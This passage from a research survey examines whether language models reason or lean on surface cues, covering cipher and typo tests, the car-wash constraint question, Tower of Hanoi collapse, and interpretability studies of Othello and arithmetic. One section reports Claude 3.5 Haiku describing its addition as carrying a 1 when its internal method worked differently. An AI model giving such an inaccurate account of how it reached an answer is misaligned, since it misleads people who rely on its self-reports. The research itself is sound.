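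Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, changed the training text in the other direction, selecting documents that brought the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same number of tokens each time. In one corpus, the average score on those benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit that the cross-entropy between the two sets of word frequencies fell. Scores on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary also tend to cover its subjects, so the models may not have relied on the words alone. But the result shows that a closer match with the training text can raise scores on some benchmarks without any wider improvement.

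Adding invented facts to the training text, as in the reversal experiments, gives researchers more control. They could measure the effect of frequency alone by varying the number of copies of each fact while keeping the wording and difficulty the same. They could then add explanations or related facts to see how much those help.

A similar experiment could test the conclusion about procedures. Researchers would train one model with texts that explain the method for a class of maths problems but without any worked answers, and another with the answers but without the explanations. If only the first model solved new problems, its success would depend on the explanations. *Nothing from Something* (2026) uses a related design on a small scale, training models on sums that never contain zero and then testing them on sums that do. Finding everything to remove from ordinary web text is difficult,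 because a textbook, program or forum reply can contain a method without naming it.

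## Tests that change the wording or facts of a question

Anyone who can use a commercial model can test it by editing questions, even though few outsiders can search or edit its training text. Researchers change either a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the spelling, or a fact that determines the answer.

Someone might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive if the car needs washing, even if they misspell the question, but walk if they only want to buy a gift card there. A model that always answers "drive" would pass a test that only adds misspellings but fail one that changes the errand to buying a gift card.

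### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived the tests in *Embers of Autoregression* from the training objective. They reasoned that a system trained to predict web text should show the effects of that training even when people give it a different task. They compare this to the way Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common on the web, when the correct output is likely text and, to a smaller extent, when the input is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule, where probability should not matter.

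The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12, but no easier to decode. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it wrongly decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

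The likelihood of the answer also had a large effect on GPT-4's accuracy. It decoded 51% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in the 13-place cipher and 11% of unlikely ones.

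McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-4 was wrong in general. A preference for likely text can also be useful, as when a person reads bad handwriting. But a cipher task provides everything needed to find the exact answer, so a model that applied the rule would not need to guess.

A year later, the same team tested a preview of o1, an OpenAI model from September 2024 trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical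 order than into reverse order. The likelihood of the answer still strongly affected accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more reasoning before unlikely answers, so these seem to have been harder for it to produce even when it got them right.

Training o1 for reasoning therefore reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a component that runs ordinary code might remove them. A model that can write and run a short decoding program doesn't have to produce the answer letter by letter.

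### Typos, spacing and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed only how problems were presented, whereas the cipher tests compare different problems of similar difficulty. They altered questions from eight widely used benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, in four ways: they introduced typos and spacing errors, put extra characters such as quotation marks around the prompt, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three experts also checked the changes most likely to affect the meaning. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the information needed for the answer.

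The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

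These are the worst cases, so a typical typo does less damage. Most of the models handled paraphrases well, which is encouraging because a paraphrase changes the wording the most. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may also tidy up the question and make it easier for another model.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from presentation. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

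Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item comes from some questions being harder than others, and V_prompt comes from a model answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 is V_prompt, so presentation accounts for two thirds. In the tests, V_prompt's share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The share can be high even when a model answers almost every question correctly, because its few errors may come mainly from presentation. Each test ran only once, so the share also includes some random variation between runs.

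Even a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between benchmark scores, but weaker evidence of shallow learning, because people misread misspelt text too, and a typo changes how a word splits into tokens.

Romanou and colleagues ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have lost less accuracy at a higher setting. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step about questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, its accuracy rose, but the errors still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

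### Programs with new inputs and new names

Computer programs suit both kinds of test because running a program gives the right answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a public benchmark in which a model must predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. They ran 684 of the functions on ten new inputs each to test whether a model's answers change correctly with the input. Separately, they renamed variables or rewrote the code in an equivalent form, which should not affect the output.

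| Model | Original question | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables | Functions with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, seems to follow these programs properly, since it almost never failed on any input. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, lost about a fifth of its accuracy when either the inputs or the code changed. Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 Nano, a much cheaper model. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression reduces overfitting.

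Another result makes benchmark contamination a plausible explanation, meaning that the training data contained test questions or their answers. When the researchers used a prompt that told the models to keep track of data types and possible errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original questions and 76.0% on the new inputs, so it did almost no better on the originals. If GPT-5.2 had memorised answers to the benchmark in its usual form, a new input, a new variable name or a new prompt would each make the question differ from the one it had memorised. Each of these changes lowered its score to between 75% and 80%. In about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the new prompt also led it to predict errors that did not occur.

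Spiess and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, as many programmers do. Models differ in how much they reason by default, so the comparison between them may partly reflect this difference.

Some of the new inputs made the programs crash, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in only 15% of these cases. The standard prompt was ambiguous, because it asks for an output and never mentions errors. When the researchers added an instruction about errors and an example, the figure rose to 81%. Most of the original failures therefore occurred because the model didn't guess that an error message counted as an answer, rather than because it didn't understand the crashes.

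### The car wash

The car-wash question comes from a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted it asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

These tests count correct answers, but "drive" may be correct for the wrong reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore used paired tests. In one version of a question, an unstated constraint applies, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. In the other version, an edit removes the constraint. They define selectivity as

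S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires when it applies, and p_R is how often the model chooses the same action when the constraint is absent. A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A and p_R of 1, so its selectivity is zero, even though it scores 100% on an ordinary test that contains only questions about washing the car. A model that always answers "walk" also has a selectivity of zero. One that answers "drive" to 95% of questions about washing the car and 15% of questions about gift cards has a selectivity of 0.80.

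The average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, and the ordinary score differs from it by

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The term p_R is the rate at which the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − p_A is the rate at which it misses a real one. An ordinary test therefore overstates a model's ability when p_R is greater than 1 − p_A.

#### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated log p(walk) − log p(drive) at each distance. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the choice should depend on distance. A model that handled the car wash question correctly should give driving the higher probability at every distance, so its score should be negative and flat.

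None of the models behaved like this. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for coffee, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Changing the errand from coffee to the car wash only lowered the scores by a roughly constant amount across distances. For example, at 10 metres Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, where it still gave walking over 100 times the probability of driving. It switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

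Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, which an ordinary test would count as understanding the problem. But its score also fell as the distance increased. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with (+0.9 for coffee at 10 metres), so a small adjustment for the errand was enough to produce the correct answer.

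This resembles the minimal model described earlier, which had one weight for "nearby" and another for errands that need the car. The models had learned that the errand matters, but they added its effect to that of distance, when the errand alone should have determined the answer. Li and colleagues claim this only about the relation between question and answer, not about what happens inside the network. They measured the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so the curves describe the models' initial responses.

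#### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues tested how widespread the problem is by giving 14 models 142 everyday questions with a hidden constraint. The models answered 84.2% correctly on average. They did worst on presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination, averaging 61.5%. Their averages on the other kinds of constraint, which included tasks beyond the available means, such as carrying a sofa on foot, and services that a shop does not offer, were between 82% and 93%. On presence constraints, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%.

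For 19 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium cue and 84% with the weak cue.

The removed-constraint versions in this set often differed from the originals in several ways, so Li and colleagues built a stricter one, CORE-100. It has 100 pairs that differ by at most two words in length and only in the fact that matters. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can easily carry. Ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, answered each question seven times by choosing between two options. These are some of the results:

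| Model | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint absent (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, which would put it first on an ordinary test. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the more cautious action when nothing required it, and it ranked fourth in selectivity.

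Models again missed presence constraints most often. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers on presence constraints, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

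#### Objections to the car-wash tests

Li and colleagues had five people rate every version of 141 candidate questions before testing any model on them, to address the objection that such questions are ambiguous (a person might walk to the car wash to check the queue, for example). They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They dropped, for example, a question that relied on jewellers not replacing watch batteries, because many do.

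The human raters also applied absent constraints in about 10% of cases, so the best models are not much worse than people. The human score of 0.867 is probably a little too high, because the same ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep. DeepSeek V4 Pro may therefore be further ahead of people than the table shows, and other models may be closer to the human score.

Another objection is that the models did not reason enough, since CORE-100 used each developer's default settings and Li and colleagues did not test larger reasoning budgets. They did test three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions for success or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With this prompt,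 the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, but its ordinary score barely changed.

Longer instructions can also reduce accuracy. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts after a short prompt that asked for structured reasoning, and every answer included the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were part of two much longer prompts from a real product, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

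The failures do not seem to come from missing knowledge. Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. The models that had missed most constraints improved by 11 to 16 points more with this clause than with an irrelevant one about the couch's grey cover. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) checks this more directly by asking a model whether the key physical claim holds, without mentioning any task. If the model answers correctly but still gives the wrong advice, it has the relevant information but does not use it.

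The question is now famous, so newer models may have learned its answer from web pages that discuss it. A paired test helps detect this, because a model that has only learned to answer "drive" will also give that answer to the gift card question.

### Correct answers without the relevant facts

If a change destroys the information that a question depends on, a model that still answers correctly may be relying on something else. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested models this way on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They removed all the nouns, which often makes the question difficult or impossible for people, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept. For example, if guessing is right 33% of the time, a model whose accuracy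 falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its advantage.

On MNLI, a well-known benchmark, the models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, which uses questions people wrote to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. The same models therefore looked more robust on MNLI than on ANLI, and model size made little difference.

Memorisation seems unlikely to be the explanation, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public OLMo training text and found the opening sentences of ANLI questions far more often (over 70% of them in two of its three parts) than those of MNLI questions (21%). Answers to questions whose text appeared there were also no more robust than answers to the others.

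The better explanation is that the way people wrote the MNLI questions left a shortcut. A word such as "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and a simple program that never sees the first sentence can answer 54% of the questions correctly. To confirm this, the researchers used two language models that they were not testing to write new questions based on Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. Some questions imitated the style of MNLI, the rest avoided its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the answers. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions than on the others. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed small words such as "not", the seven models they tested did better on the questions that avoided the cues.

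When given the complete questions, the models correctly answered 93% to 98% of those without cues, so they could draw inferences and still benefit from a shortcut where one was available. Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that always reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%). This may mean that reasoning reduces reliance on such cues, but the evidence comes from one model and 400 questions per benchmark.

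A model can also answer correctly without the evidence because it has already learned the facts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, without the research passages that normally accompany them. The models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, and the researchers found no cues in the questions that explained this. Most likely, the models had already learned the biology. The scores still provide little evidence about whether the models would detect a passage that contradicts what they have learned.

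### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people test a whole subject with a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works and why it may not work for language models. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write every haiku wrongly. A correct definition rules out that mistake and most others that people make.

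The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in ways people do not may pass the keystone and still misuse the concept elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

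"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The failure rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 each for writing an example and for editing one.

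The models got about 27% of these yes-or-no questions wrong. The figure of 0.55 is double that error rate. Guessing would get half of the questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 equal to guessing.

The argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it. But many students can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan, and experts may disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. Rhymes are especially hard for models because they depend on sound, which tokens do not directly represent. The study shows convincingly that a good definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could apply the concept, but less convincingly that the models' misunderstandings are unlike any found in people.

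### Longer versions of the same puzzle

The last kind of change makes a problem longer without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *The Illusion of Thinking* partly because they suspected contamination in mathematics benchmarks. People did better on a 2025 American mathematics exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier. Models did worse on the 2025 exam, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in their training data.

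Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, eventually to zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

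Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of this came from the test's design. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek R1 could write at most 64,000. Some outputs stopped early, with a note that this was to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one.

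Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with k places can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure.

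The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but the one about length explains only part of the result. The limit of 64,000 tokens would allow about 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed before 9. Lawsen also admits that the test with programs was small. It measured something different from the original test, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory.

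*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the collapse, which is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves without an error 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Performance can therefore collapse without a sudden loss of ability. The researchers relabelled the disks at random so that the models could not copy a known solution. The same collapse occurred, and it fitted a formula for accumulating small errors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It also describes a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi as local errors compound.

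The broadest conclusion of *The Illusion of Thinking* does not hold for current systems. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes.

One of the original results is harder to explain by length or accumulating errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. If so, this is the same effect that McCoy and colleagues found when GPT-4 did much better on a common cipher than on an equally simple rare one.

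## What researchers find inside the networks

Edited questions test only a model's answers. Researchers who have its weights can also study its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which reads it and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons respond to patterns in the list. After the last layer, the network turns the list for the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

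### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers train a probe, the simple function that reads a property from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. To test whether a model keeps track of a board game, for example, they run it on thousands of games, record its activations x after each move and label them with the true contents of one square. A linear probe then learns a table of weights W such that

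P(contents of the square) = softmax(Wx)

where softmax turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

A probe can be accurate even if the model never computed the information, because the probe itself may be extracting it from traces of the input. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use, in which case altering that information would not change the model's output.

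To test whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers keep the prompt the same, change some of the activations and see how the output changes. They may set a few neurons to zero, push the activations in a chosen direction or copy in activations from another prompt (patching). Random damage would also alter the output, so it has to change in the way expected if the model uses that information. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to change the targeted information without corrupting the rest, and compares the edit with random and wrongly aimed ones.

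*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes both tests in its definition of a world representation, much as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do for a world model. Research in this field does not always meet that standard. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues complain that some causal conclusions go beyond the evidence and that some findings do not carry over to other cases.

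### A board position inside a move predictor

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but it doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The training data listed the squares played in each game but did not include the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error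 rate was 0.02%.

Linear probes trained to tell whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% when they were trained on a network with random weights. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the random network.

The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model was not recalling positions from training.

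Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. It represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, against 75% for a linear probe for colours. A disc that is "mine" is black when Black is about to move and white otherwise, so no single direction in the activations stands for black. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc with one addition:

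x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction for "mine" or "yours" and α sets the strength of the push. The push left 0.10 errors on average. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

These experiments are strong evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can represent the state behind them and use it. They don't show how the network works out the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that the obvious method, starting from the opening position and updating it after every move, would require a transformer to have about as many layers as there are moves. A game can have up to 60 moves, and this network has eight layers.

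Researchers who examined the network's individual neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a move captures discs in a line from the new one, but it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers thought the network probably works out the board entirely from such rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more general method.

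The Othello network can sometimes predict legal moves without the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler cues. This fits the inductive bias probe's finding that Othello models learn mainly what they need to predict legal moves.

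### How partial rules produce a sum

Arithmetic offers a similar test in models trained on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons. This network uses 30 million units called features, which more often stand for one recognisable thing. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer.

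The model handles the sum along two paths at once:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | Stored rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | Adding such numbers gives about 92 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 ends in 5 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone, because the first cannot distinguish 92 from 95 and the second allows any number ending in 5. Those numbers are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick the right one, which for an estimate of 92 is 95.

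The model does not carry a 1 at any point in this process. Yet when the researchers asked how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The same features were active in this longer conversation, so the model had not switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate adjustment of its weights, so the description did not have to match the method.

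The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. The same feature was active when the model was about to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic it could reuse in different contexts, although that piece supplies only the last digit.

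In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many neurons in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, that each apply a simple rule. When the model calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers call this unordered collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

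They tested this account by setting neurons to zero. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right, and the researchers assigned 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule. On problems where a rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points when they removed all the neurons of that type. It fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. In Pythia, whose developers released versions from throughout training, the same kind of rules already produced the correct answers early in training and gradually settled into their final form.

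### When a collection of rules is shallow

A partial rule is not necessarily a shortcut. A shortcut depends on a coincidence in the training data, but the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5 is always true. The Othello rule about A4 is closer to a shortcut because it is only usually right, but the network has other rules that correct it. A collection of rules that gave the right answer in every possible case would be reliable, and calling it shallow would only mean that it was inelegant.

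*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the machinery that carries the algorithm out. For example, a complete table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 999 and the school method of addition solve the same problem within that range with different algorithms. The table needs a million entries, while the school method needs the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Their answers are identical within the range, but a sum of four-digit numbers would distinguish them because the table has no entry for it.

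Errors can also reveal the method. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85 instead of 95. A system that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit could err in either direction, giving 85 or 105. It should also make most of its mistakes when the estimate falls about halfway between two possible answers with that last digit, whether or not the sum involves a carry. A general method should be about equally accurate on common and rare numbers, apart from slips. Damage to one part of it should affect many kinds of problem, not only those that match a particular rule.

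By these standards, the collection of rules in Llama3-8B is incomplete. The model makes mistakes even on numbers up to 1,000, all of which are single tokens for it. Nikankin and colleagues expected the failures to come from a shortage of rules, but slightly more neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. Those neurons gave the correct answer too little support. The researchers add that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

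Later work on a close relative of this model found something more like a general method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months as the researchers had expected. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

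The evidence comes from patching in both directions. When the researchers copied the activations for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer "14".

The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which tracks the sum on a repeating cycle of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the cycle of 2 indicates an even number and the cycle of 5 indicates a remainder of 4 after division by 5, so together they fix the last digit as 4. The longer cycles separate 14 from 4, 24 and 34. All six lengths divide 100, so none of the cycles can distinguish 14 from 114, and patching sometimes produced 114.

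Each group therefore supplies a partial rule, like "the sum ends in 5", but together they form a compact adder that works across several subjects. Whether to call this an algorithm or a well-organised set of heuristics is partly a matter of taste. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that its methods do not rule out exact computation. Outside language, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, also a transformer, represents good future moves and in some positions depends on these representations to choose its next move.

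### Connecting words with scenes

The Othello and arithmetic studies mostly examined networks after training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed small models during training to see when they began to use a described scene to predict what someone would say in it. Symbol grounding is how words get their meaning from things in the world. The researchers used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what people were doing. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in a note is related to "book" in speech.

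In the test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". A model that has made the connection should give the spoken word "book" a higher probability than it would if the note had mentioned a toy. The measure is

G = log [ P("book" | note about a book) / P("book" | note about something else) ]

averaged over 100 nouns, 10 contexts for each and 99 mismatched notes. If the matching note raised the probability from 2% to 8%, for instance, G would be log 4, or 2 bits.

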